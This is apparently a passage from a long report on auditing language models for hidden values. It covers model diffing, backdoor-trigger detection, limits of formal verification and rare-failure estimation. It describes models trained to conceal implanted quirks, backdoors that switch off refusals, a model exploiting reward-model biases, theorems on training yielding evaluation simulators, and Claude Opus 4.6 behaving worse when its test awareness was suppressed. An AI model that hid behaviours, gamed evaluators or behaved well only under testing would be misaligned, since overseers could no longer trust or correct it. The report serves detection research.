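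Karvonen and colleagues explain the contrast by what the tools have to detect. If a fine-tuned model has learned to keep a word secret, an auditor can search its activations at the start of a reply for a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation, since an implanted behaviour often shows up as something out of place. In the randomNum example nothing is out of place, because the cause is two words visible in the prompt, and the auditor has to determine whether they led to the error. The tools usually described both the words and the error, but the natural-language autoencoder stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour.

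The questions in this experiment were about why a model gave a particular answer, not whether it had hidden values. Karvonen and colleagues point out in a summary of the work that most of the behaviours were fairly simple, such as a coding mistake. A model that writes code to fool whoever grades it might represent its aim more clearly. The predictors also couldn't alter the activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. The tools' failure on checkable cases still matters, because developers mostly want to use them on cases whose answers nobody can check.

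Implanted behaviours can also make auditing look harder than it is. The 56 models in AuditBench were trained not to confess, while an ordinary model with an accidental bias may never have had such training. A value that influences many kinds of conversation might also be easy to notice by talking to the model, as flattery was. The models' behaviour is also tied to a character called PRISM-4. Han and colleagues found that values a model expresses because of its prompt partly differ inside the network from values it expresses without one, so a tool might do better or worse on a value that doesn't depend on a name in the prompt.

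Researchers also don't know all the behaviours of their own model organisms. After training, Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 of the investigator's records for unintended behaviours. In about a fifth of the records they checked, the target had continued past the end of its reply and written the user's next message. They traced this to an error in the data for the stricter training against confession, corrected it, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. An earlier figure of about 37% for chat alone dates from before the correction. All 56 models also keep the base model's own quirks, so an investigator might report a real fault and have the guess marked wrong.

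Nobody knows which of the four kinds of training a real hidden value would resemble, so a developer can't apply a single catch rate from AuditBench to a new model. The rates range from 86.6% for the best tool on the easiest models to an average of 22.2% on the hardest. An investigator who guesses correctly has also identified only the disposition and learned nothing about the structure responsible for it. If they have a model complete documents and discover that it favours Russia, they still can't say whether the same structure affects other subjects.

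Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their tools may have failed to reveal causes because the tools are too crude or because the agents need more help using them. They also suggest that activations alone may not contain enough information to identify causes, in which case an inspector would have to examine the weights.

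## Reading the weight changes left by fine-tuning

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) reports more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B alone on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Anyone who downloads one can usually also download the original, subtract its weights from those of the fine-tuned model and study only what fine-tuning changed. Researchers call such comparisons *model diffing*.

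The small networks A and B show why this is attractive. Suppose someone made B by fine-tuning a copy of A that had a spare unit with all its weights at zero. Subtracting A's weights from B's leaves only an incoming weight of 1, a threshold of 100 and an outgoing weight of −2. Everything else cancels, so an inspector doesn't have to search the rest of the network for the switch.

However, the subtraction isolates only the basis of a change in the network's dispositions. If A already had a fault, B inherits it, and the subtraction cancels it too. The effect of a change also depends on the weights it is added to. For example, the two units both computed 6x until the same edit made them differ.

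### Decomposing a small matrix

The difference between a language model's weights before and after fine-tuning contains billions of numbers, so researchers need a way to summarise it. The weights in each layer form matrices, tables of numbers that turn one list of activations into another. Suppose fine-tuning changes a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (2, 3) into one with rows (6, 4) and (−2, −2). The difference, ΔW, has rows (5, 4) and (−4, −5).

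*Singular value decomposition* (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one input direction v and writes along one output direction u. Its singular value σ is the factor by which it stretches an input along v. The parts are ordered by singular value, largest first. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The example has two parts.

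| | Rows of the part | What it does | Singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First part | (4.5, 4.5) and (−4.5, −4.5) | turns (1, 1) into (9, −9) | 9 |
| Second part | (0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) | turns (1, −1) into (1, 1) | 1 |

*Rank truncation* keeps the largest parts and drops the rest. On the input (3, 1), the full ΔW adds (19, −17) to the output, and the first part alone adds (18, −18). These are close because the first part is much larger than the second. The *stable rank* measures this dominance as the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square. It is 82/81, or about 1.01, in this example, and would be 2 if the two parts were equally strong.

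### Keeping one direction in the AuditBench models

A 2026 workshop paper by Atharv Naphade and colleagues, *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, applies rank truncation to the 56 AuditBench models. A forum post on the same method, *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, gives the details. The researchers reduced every matrix of weight changes to its first component and added the results back to the original model. They then asked 15 questions that invited the model to confess, and an investigator based on OpenAI's GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses at the hidden behavior.

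The model that flatters Anthropic's researchers was asked in a "private confession box" for a quirk it would rather not mention. The full version said vaguely that it might hedge too much. The truncated version said that it might be too agreeable with people who claimed certain professional affiliations, and suggested testing this by presenting different personas.

The investigator succeeded on 85–98% of attempts with document-trained models but only 18–38% with conversation-trained ones. Its average success rate was higher than that of every tool in AuditBench, though those tools, unlike this method, didn't need the original model. The comparison is also inexact because AuditBench's investigator ran on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. AuditBench's best black-box tool reached 86.6% on the easiest document-trained models, so the method probably improved more on those trained more strictly not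 to confess.

The post suggests that the first part of each matrix carries the hidden behaviour and the weaker parts carry the training to conceal it. It calls this speculative, since training doesn't guarantee that the behaviour and its concealment end up in separate parts. A simpler explanation is that concealment is fragile and any weakening of the update damages it. Researchers could test these explanations by shrinking the whole update by a constant factor, or by keeping only the second part, and asking the same questions.

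Removing the concealment can at best restore a model's earlier tendency to confess, which was much stronger in the document-trained models. The method did well on obvious behaviours such as deferring to users, and worst on behaviours that appear only in particular circumstances, such as data poisoning.

Some of the concentration in few directions comes from how Sheshadri and colleagues built the models. They used *LoRA*, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the update:

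W_after = W_before + BA

If B has r columns, the update can have at most r parts, usually far fewer than the thousands a full matrix could have. The post shows the distribution of stable ranks for one adapter, and most of them lie between 1 and 2. A limit of, say, r = 8 would not force them that low, so training concentrated the update further. Whether full fine-tuning also concentrates its updates is an open question, according to the post.

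The model from the 2025 exercise with human auditors was a harder case. It had learned to exploit 52 supposed biases in the systems that score models' answers. One was a preference for needless decimal places, as in "do 15.0 push-ups". This model was also a LoRA fine-tune, but its stable ranks were much higher. With one part per matrix, the investigator identified none of the 52 biases. With two or three parts it identified three, and with three it also began to suspect that the scoring systems were the common cause. If one direction can capture a narrow habit but not 52 related ones, a broad value may need many more directions.

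### Amplifying the difference between output probabilities

The workshop paper also describes a black-box rival, *adversarial decoding*, which never opens the weights. It compares the probabilities that the fine-tuned model and a reference model give to each possible next token and exaggerates the differences. In its basic form, such amplification draws token u with a probability proportional to

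p_new(u) × (p_new(u) / p_ref(u))^α

where α sets the strength. Suppose that the fine-tuned model gives a revealing word a 2% chance, the reference gives it 0.1%, and all other words share the rest. With α = 0 the chance remains 2%. With α = 1 it rises to 29%, and with α = 2 to 89%. A word that the concealment training has made too rare to appear in ordinary answers can thus become common.

The paper's abstract reports that adversarial decoding matches rank truncation, and that it also works without the original model if a model with a safety prompt is used as the reference. If so, inspecting the weights gave no advantage on this benchmark. Calling adversarial decoding "black-box" is slightly generous, though, because the auditor needs the output probabilities as well as the text, and many commercial services don't supply them in full.

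*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) swaps the two models in the formula. It starts from the original model and moves away from the fine-tuned one, which should make the failures that fine-tuning suppressed frequent enough to count.

Amplification can miss rare words, because the α needed to make them appear may be large enough to make the text incoherent. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem because it generates no text. It runs both models on ordinary web text, records at each position which tokens the fine-tuned model favours more than the original does, and counts how often each token appears in these lists. A model fine-tuned on cake recipes may slightly favour "cake" even in an unrelated article. On models with implanted biases, one pass found words related to about a third of the biases.

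### Traces on unrelated text

The cake example comes from earlier work on activations, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025). They ran original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 pieces of web text and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations over the first five tokens. To translate this average into words, they inserted it into another prompt and recorded what the model predicted next. They also used the average to steer the fine-tuned model, which then produced text resembling the fine-tuning data.

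The 33 target models had between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. Most had learned false facts from invented documents. Others had learned to give bad advice, to hide a secret word or, in one case, to love cats after training only on sequences of numbers. An investigating agent that saw the activation results and could send the models five prompts identified the general aim of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent with 50 prompts and no activation results did so in 39%. The first agent got most of the specific details right in 30% of cases, and the second in 1%.

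Minder and colleagues took this as a warning about the kind of test model they had used. All the fine-tuning documents shared a subject, so a model could predict them better by keeping that subject active all the time. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with the original model's. Predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models, and predictions of ordinary text improved in two.

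Mixing unrelated documents into the training data removed most of the trace. One unrelated document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened it substantially, and with equal numbers the agents on average failed to identify even the subject. In some models the dilution also weakened the false belief, so part of the trace may have disappeared because the model learned the belief less well. Kocher and colleagues' method found relevant words more reliably than the activation method at every dilution they tried, up to two unrelated documents for each relevant one.

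Broad training, such as the kind that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, left little or no detectable trace in the activation averages. Developers train honesty across many subjects at once, so this method is poorly suited to detecting it. The method averages activations over text unrelated to the training, so it can pick up only a bias that is always active. A tendency to tell the truth when a customer asks about refunds would barely change the activations on the first five words of an article about football.

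### Using weight changes as alarms

The simplest weight-based checks reduce the whole update to a score. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) uses two of them as baselines, one based on the size of the update and one on statistics of its singular values. A high score suggests that harmful fine-tuning took place but doesn't show what the model learned.

Zhong and Raghunathan use the directions of the weight changes to monitor a fine-tuned model. In each layer, they take two matrices that write into the residual stream and keep the 20 strongest output directions of the change fine-tuning made to each matrix. While the model serves ordinary users, a monitor measures how closely the model's activations align with each direction and records the highest and lowest values. It flags any new conversation that goes outside that range.

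They tested this on models with a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour switched on by a secret phrase called the trigger. These models refused harmful requests unless the trigger was present. In eight of nine set-ups, the monitor flagged at least 93% of the triggered conversations and fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. In the ninth it flagged only 67% of the triggered conversations. They attribute this to trigger words, such as "OpenAI", that were also common in the ordinary conversations. The monitor needs no examples of the backdoor in advance, but it can detect it only when somebody uses the trigger.

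The same directions revealed something about broad fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through the chat versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama and had GPT-5.1 summarise the ten conversations at each end of every direction. The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 of Qwen's directions and for one or two in each of the other models. On 50 prompts that suited an emoji, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Weight differences may have revealed more than averages over unrelated text because they include every change, even one that matters only in certain conversations.

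The lack of a direction for a topic is weak evidence that fine-tuning didn't cover it. Political content made up roughly 2–4% of the samples from OLMo's fine-tuning data, yet none of the model's directions had a political summary. The directions come from the weights alone, but their summaries depend on which conversations the researchers supplied, so a direction that responds only to a trigger absent from those conversations would get a misleading summary or none.

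### When a readable trace is not the cause

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, also did without a sample, at least for the suspect model, which does not have to be run. The method scores every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the changes in the early layers act on it. The token rankings from two harmless, unrelated fine-tunes of one model were similar, with a correlation of 0.78, so most of the signal came from the original model. Khilar corrected for this by comparing each token's score with its scores in several harmless fine-tunes. After this correction, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models.

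Khilar next restored the original values of all the weights the method had read, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. On Lewis's definition, a basis must be a cause of the response, and these weights were at least not a necessary cause. Khilar concludes that the trace is a correlate of the trigger. However, no block of four layers was necessary for the backdoor but the first eight together were, so the trace could also be one of several overlapping mechanisms, as when a cloth absorbs water through both its fibres and its weave. Either way, a developer who found and deleted the trace would still have a backdoored model.

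In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared weight, activation and output differences on the same backdoors. One model mentioned whales in 94% of answers with the trigger and in none without it. Their best weight-based method translated each direction into words using an estimate of what the later layers would do to it, and ranked "whale" first out of 72,558 candidates. Simply comparing output probabilities also ranked it first.

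For each backdoored model, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. When the backdoor removed refusals, refusal words ranked high in the weight changes. In the LoRA version, however, they ranked just as high in the control, which had no backdoor and had only been trained to refuse. The ranking therefore showed that fine-tuning had affected refusal, but not whether it had strengthened or weakened it. Petrowitsch and colleagues also found that every method failed on some backdoor or on some model trained to evade it.

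The methods therefore leave an auditor with different amounts of work.

| Method | What it compares | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Size and singular-value scores | Weights | A sign that something changed |
| Rank truncation | Weights | An altered model that shows or admits the behaviour more readily |
| Adversarial decoding | Output probabilities | Answers in which the behaviour is exaggerated |
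| Zhong and Raghunathan | Weights, then activations in use | An alarm on unusual conversations, and rough labels for directions |
| Khilar | Weights | A candidate trigger word to test |
| Minder and colleagues | Activations on unrelated text | Words and sample text about the subject of the training |
| Kocher and colleagues | Output probabilities on unrelated text | A list of favoured words |

None of them by itself produces a statement such as "this model deceives customers when a commission is at stake". Someone has to turn the words or answers into a hypothesis and then test it against the model's behaviour.

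### When there is no model from before

All these comparisons need a reference model that the auditor trusts, because a fault that both models share disappears in the subtraction. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the weights of fine-tuned models without subtracting anything, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

A more basic limitation is that the method can't isolate values a model learns in pretraining. Pretraining typically starts from random weights, which encode no values or abilities, so subtracting them leaves roughly the whole model, with its honesty still mixed in with its spelling and arithmetic.

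Some methods don't need an earlier version of the model. A *crosscoder* is a network that learns one shared list of features for the activations of two models, so features that only one model uses stand out. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends this method to models with different designs, and presents it as a first step that needs checking by other means. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that an approach based on a language model did about as well as one using sparse autoencoders, and usually described differences in more abstract terms. Comparing a model with an unrelated one shows an auditor only how the two differ, so both approaches could miss a tendency to flatter users if both models have it.

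*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) fine-tuned only 3–25% of a model's weights towards a behaviour, which made the behaviour more conspicuous in models that already had it than in those that didn't. The paper applied this method to seven AuditBench models and to behaviours that nobody had implanted. Training too many weights teaches the behaviour to every model, which removes the difference. The auditor also has to suspect a particular behaviour before starting.

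A developer is better placed than an outsider because it can save the weights at intervals throughout training and subtract each copy from the next. This would help it find a value that appeared suddenly in one stage. But a value that grew slightly stronger in every stage, while the model was also learning chemistry and French, would make up a small part of every difference. The experience with 52 biases suggests that keeping only the strongest directions would discard much of that part.

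## What can be proved from a network's weights

Comparing weights from before and after fine-tuning gives an auditor clues that still need testing on particular inputs. A mathematical proof from the weights could cover every input, including those nobody will ever try. For a very small network, such a proof takes a few lines.

### One harmful input in a million

Consider a network with a single unit and 20 inputs, each of which is either 0 or 1. It computes

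y = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₀ − 19)

There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs. If all 20 bits are 1, the sum is 20 and y is 1. For every other input, the sum is at most 19 and y is 0. Suppose a positive output is harmful. A tester who tries 10,000 random inputs has about a 99% chance of seeing only zeros, since (1 − 1/1,048,576)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99. The 3/n bound would then put the rate of harm below 0.03%, which is about 300 times the true rate.

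Someone who reads the weights doesn't need to run any tests. Every input has a weight of 1, so switching an input on can only raise the sum. With all the inputs on, the sum is 20, which exceeds the threshold by 1, and switching off any of them brings the output back to 0. This proves that the only harmful combination is the one with every input on.

A tester could match the proof by trying all million input combinations, which a computer can do almost instantly. With 300 inputs and a threshold of 299, there would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations to try but only 15 times as many weights to read. The weights contain the information that the tests miss, though it is hard to extract from a network with more than one unit.

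### Why larger networks are hard to check

In the one-unit network, every input pushes the result in a known direction. In a network with many units, switching on an input may raise one unit and lower another. Suppose a, b and c are each 1 for true or 0 for false, and consider the rule "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". The unit max(0, b − a − c) outputs 1 if the three values break the rule and 0 if they obey it. We can build one such unit for each of a thousand rules, add their outputs to get the number V of broken rules, and let a last unit compute max(0, 1 − V). The output is positive if the input obeys all thousand rules and 0 otherwise. Anyone can read this network's weights, which are all 1 or −1, but finding out whether its output can ever be positive requires finding out whether all thousand rules can hold at once.

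That is the satisfiability problem, the first problem proved to be *NP-complete*. A problem is NP-complete if proposed solutions can be checked quickly, and if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe none exists.

*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that it is NP-complete to decide whether some permitted input leads to an output of a specified kind, even for networks with just one layer and very simple specifications. The paper attributes the difficulty to the units, not the inputs. Given a guess about which units are active and which output zero, the rest of the calculation is linear and standard algorithms can do it quickly, but 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns of activity.

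The question can be hard even for networks with few inputs. The small network B, which behaves differently above 100, takes one number and is easy to read. But *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that the question is still NP-complete for deep networks that take one number between 0 and 1 and have at most four units in each layer. Even an approximate answer can be hard to get, because distinguishing a network whose lowest output is 0 from one whose lowest output is well above 0 is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

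The corresponding question can be harder for transformers. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) shows that it is undecidable for the idealised transformers that theorists usually study, which means no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. An algorithm does exist if the transformer stores its numbers with fixed precision, as real computers do. But some versions of the problem are then NEXPTIME-hard, so provably no algorithm can solve every case quickly.

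An input that triggers a harmful output is a short proof that a network is unsafe, but there may be no short proof that a network is safe on every input. Checking that all outputs are acceptable is a problem in the class coNP, and most researchers expect some "yes" answers to problems in this class to have only very long proofs. A network may therefore be safe even if an auditor fails to find a proof.

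These results are about the hardest networks of each kind, and the 20-input unit shows that some are easy. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) says it is unclear which simplifying assumptions trained networks satisfy, and concludes that verifiers need heuristics, or networks trained to be easy to verify. An annual competition compares the available verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of benchmark problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round. Much of the work in this field proves *local robustness*, which means that small changes to a particular input, such as slightly different pixels in a photograph,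 can't change the network's answer.

According to *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), existing guarantees for large language models apply to software wrapped around the model, to its statistical behaviour on a distribution of prompts, or to records of its actions, but not to the worst case of the transformer's own computation.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, used verifiers to check the tools auditors use to read activations. In their example, a sparse autoencoder's strongest features for a sentence about culturing a pathogen describe pathogens, but after a word is replaced by a synonym, they describe workplace culture. Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how far an autoencoder's reconstruction can depart from the real activations of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, when words are replaced by synonyms. Retraining the autoencoder to make verification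 easier lowered the limit at one layer by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to survive a rewording. Part of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next token for 21% of the smallest rewordings.

Ladner and Althoff treated each layer separately because their verifiers can't yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) also use verifiers, in their case to find the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour and prove that these parts agree with the full network across a continuous region of inputs.

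### Proofs based on how a small transformer works

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried to shorten proofs about a network's performance by first working out how the network does its task. They trained 151 small transformers, each from different random weights, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. They wanted to prove a lower bound on each one's accuracy over all possible sequences. The obvious proof runs the model on all 64⁴ sequences, about 17 million. It gives the exact accuracy, but its length grows exponentially with the length of the sequences.

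Gross and colleagues then examined the weights. A transformer's *attention* determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. In these models, increasing a number by one multiplied the attention it received by roughly 3.4, and the models copied whatever they attended to. In the sequence 5, 40, 20, 12, the 40 therefore gets about 50 billion times as much attention as the 20, and the model outputs 40.

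This understanding lets a proof skip most of the sequences. For transformers of this kind, correct answers on certain simple sequences guarantee correct answers on mixtures of them. To cover 5, 40, 20, 12, a proof roughly needs to check only sequences that contain 40, end in 12 and include at most one other number from the original. Shorter proofs avoid checking combinations of three numbers by considering two at a time and assuming the worst about the third. The table gives averages over the 151 models. Its last column counts the free parameters that the proof leaves unexplained, which the researchers use to measure how little understanding it uses.

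| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Two numbers at a time | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The models' real accuracy is 99.92% in every row, and only the accuracy that the proof can guarantee falls. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was stronger when the explanation used in the proof fitted the model better. For instance, some proofs used singular value decomposition to replace the matrix that governs attention with its largest component, and these gave the strongest guarantees for models where that component was most dominant.

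A guarantee about average accuracy doesn't rule out rare failures. A model with a proven accuracy of at least 95.31% could still answer wrongly on almost 800,000 of the 17 million sequences, and the proof doesn't identify which ones. To rule out one harmful input in a million, a proof would have to show that the property holds for every input.

The larger obstacle is that errors can compound. A proof that approximates part of a network has to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. If each layer can at most double an error, the proof has to allow for an error of 0.01 growing to about 41 after 12 layers, even if the errors in the real network mostly cancel out. Gross and colleagues had this problem within a single layer. When they approximated each of the matrices behind the attention separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which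 made the guarantee useless.

The method can also expose gaps in an explanation. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied it to 100 networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Proofs based on an explanation of how the networks worked guaranteed an accuracy near 100% for about half of them and 0% for the rest. The researchers found that many of the networks in the second group did not work as the explanation described, which ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed.

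So far researchers have had to write such proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate them automatically from a crosscoder, which here learns a shared list of features for several layers of the same model. In a model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories, the error terms were small enough for a useful guarantee within a layer but not for the whole model. According to the paper, the procedure is not yet practical for large models. It also aims to prove only that the model does well on its training data. Such a proof would show that the explanation is good, but it would not cover other inputs.

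### Estimating rare outputs without running the model

For many purposes, a reliable estimate of how often a model fails would be nearly as useful as a proof that it never does. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) defined the task as estimating the probability that a model's output has a given yes-or-no property when its input is drawn from a given distribution. With any practical number of samples, random sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. The paper studied a very simple property, whether the model's top prediction is a particular token.

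*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. It treats the rare output as a region in the space of final-layer activations and estimates how often the activations fall there. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) still sample from the model, but they use its internal representations to direct more of the samples to partly written answers that seem likely to end in the rare event.

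Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate a network's average output from its weights, without sampling inputs. For example, a unit might have weights 3 and 4 and two independent inputs that follow the standard normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Its weighted sum, z, is then also normal, with mean 0 and variance 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. A known formula gives the average of max(0, z) as 5/√(2π), or about 2.0.

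Later layers are harder, because the outputs of the first layer are never negative and so not normally distributed. The method therefore passes a summary of the activations from layer to layer. The summary gives their averages, how they vary together and, for more accuracy, higher-order *cumulants*, which measure how far a distribution departs from a normal one.

A rough summary of the 20-input unit uses only the mean and variance of its sum, which are 10 and 5 if each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A normal distribution with that mean and variance gives a sum of 20 a chance of about 1 in 93,000. This is 11 times too high, but it is a better warning than the estimate of zero that 10,000 tests would usually give.

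Wu and colleagues tested the full method on networks with up to 256 units per layer. For the same amount of computation, its squared error was about 1,000 times lower than sampling's in networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times lower in networks with four. With eight, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling. The method did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,700 samples, it estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error below 30%.

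These networks were untrained, with random weights, so they had no values to find. The method has good guarantees only for such networks, which may be why it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training when Wu and colleagues used it to train a small network to imitate another. It also needs a formula for the distribution of inputs, and nobody has one for what people type to a chatbot. The researchers conjecture that a method that reasons from the weights can match any sampling method if it also has the history of how training selected those weights. By this reasoning, one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

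Verification is also harder when someone has chosen the network adversarially. According to *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), under cryptographic assumptions, some networks have extra behaviour that no feasible procedure can find, even with full access to the weights. This limit may not apply to the cases that most concern developers, because *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that it doesn't cover behaviour implanted through training data. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) also shows that in some cases a defender can remove hidden behaviour without detecting it.

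### Training that cannot guarantee honesty

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that training based only on behaviour can't guarantee that a model is honest. If it could, nobody would have to prove the model's honesty from its weights afterwards. The paper studies a problem that Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed in 2021, which is how to train an AI system to report what it knows, including facts that its questioners can't observe.

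In one of Friedl and colleagues' examples, developers train a system to predict whether pieces of code are correct, using labels from a human engineer. All the training labels are right. The system might learn to report whether the code is correct, or it might learn to predict what the engineer would say. Either system would match every training label. They differ on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, where the second system will call the code correct even if it has found the bug. The researchers call this second system an *evaluation simulator*. Their main theorem makes three assumptions.

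1. Training rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess.
2. The evaluator makes no mistakes in the training situations but would make some elsewhere.
3. The training method is indifferent between systems that perform optimally in all the training situations.

Training may therefore produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. If the evaluator's mistakes occur in training and follow a pattern the system can learn, then by a second theorem every sufficiently capable system will be dishonest, because copying the mistakes earns more reward than honesty.

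The theorems also rely on the simplifying assumptions that the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables, that the system is never wrong about what it directly observes, and that each question asks for the value of one variable. Real systems may have concepts that people lack, and Friedl and colleagues note that in that case it is hard even to define an honest answer.

This theorem depends mostly on its third assumption, as Santos-Grueiro's theorem about tests depends mostly on the assumption of two indistinguishable hypotheses. Actual training methods are not indifferent, since they reach some solutions more easily than others. They might favour honest systems or evaluation simulators. This theorem doesn't show which, only that good behaviour in training doesn't guarantee honesty.

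The result also leaves open what developers could achieve by looking inside the system. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback during training. If an honest system and an evaluation simulator run on the same program, their weights must differ. The theorem doesn't rule out telling them apart by inspection, although the hardness results suggest this could be very difficult.

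### A value needs a formal statement

Before anyone can prove that a model is honest, they have to state exactly what they want to prove. Gross and colleagues' method covers "any aspect of model performance for which we have a formal specification", and methods for estimating rare outputs also need a precisely defined property. Honesty is harder to specify than a property like "outputs the largest of four numbers".

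The travel agency's database lists a £90 flight and a £140 flight. A developer could specify that when a customer asks for something cheaper than £140, the answer must contain "£90". A computer can check whether an answer meets this rule, and in principle someone could prove from the weights that the assistant's answers will. But the assistant would also meet the rule by writing "Avoid the £90 flight, because that airline always cancels", even if the airline never does. The developer could add a rule against false statements about cancellations, but would then need rules about luggage, refunds and everything else an assistant might lie about. Honesty is a disposition with many kinds of stimulus and manifestation, so no short list of such rules is likely to capture it.

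A developer might instead define an honest answer as one that a second model, the judge, labels honest. This definition is precise because the judge is also a program. But the theorem would then be about both models, and the judge could be wrong on inputs where nobody has checked it. An assistant that had learned only to satisfy the judge would meet the specification, as an evaluation simulator does.

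Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if it states the value that the system itself considers most probable, given what it has observed. This definition doesn't depend on a judge. In their example, a football referee wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes, so he ignores their accurate report and disallows a good goal. His decision is mistaken but honest, because it reflects what he believes. To prove that a language model is honest in this sense, one would have to identify its beliefs and the probabilities it assigns to them in the weights, then show that its answers match them. This is close to the problem of Karl, in which an interpreter has to work out Karl's beliefs from the physical facts about him.

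AI systems may soon make proofs much easier to produce. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), which is about software in general, reports that the leading models of late 2025 became much better at writing formal proofs. Nobody has to trust the model that writes a proof, because a simple checking program rejects any proof with a faulty step. But the checker doesn't test whether the statement being proved is the one the developer should have wanted. It would accept a valid proof that the assistant always mentions the £90 flight, even if the assistant mentioned it only to warn customers away.

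## Internal inspection of frontier models before release

A developer assessing a new model before release doesn't know in advance what an inspection should find, unlike researchers who have implanted a behaviour themselves. Developers publish their assessments in *system cards*, documents that accompany a release. Most of the evidence in them comes from observing the model's behaviour. Anthropic also reports what it found in the activations of its Claude models.

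In November 2025, Anthropic said the topics it had investigated in Claude Opus 4.5 included evaluation awareness, in which a model's behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested. By February 2026, Anthropic was suppressing this awareness inside a model to see what changed.

### Suppressing the representation of a test

Investigators exposed Volkswagen's software, which detected emissions tests, by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. An unreleased model has no real users to observe, but a developer can alter the activations that represent being tested while running a test. If recognising the test keeps the model from showing a disposition to misbehave, as packing keeps a fragile cup from breaking, then suppressing that recognition should bring out the misbehaviour.

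Anthropic tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 by inhibiting the model's representations of evaluation awareness and repeating its automated behavioural audit, in which one model puts another through invented scenarios and a judge model scores the result. The audit showed "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", as quoted by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model cooperated more with harmful system prompts and with users who wanted help doing harm. Results on other evaluations changed little.

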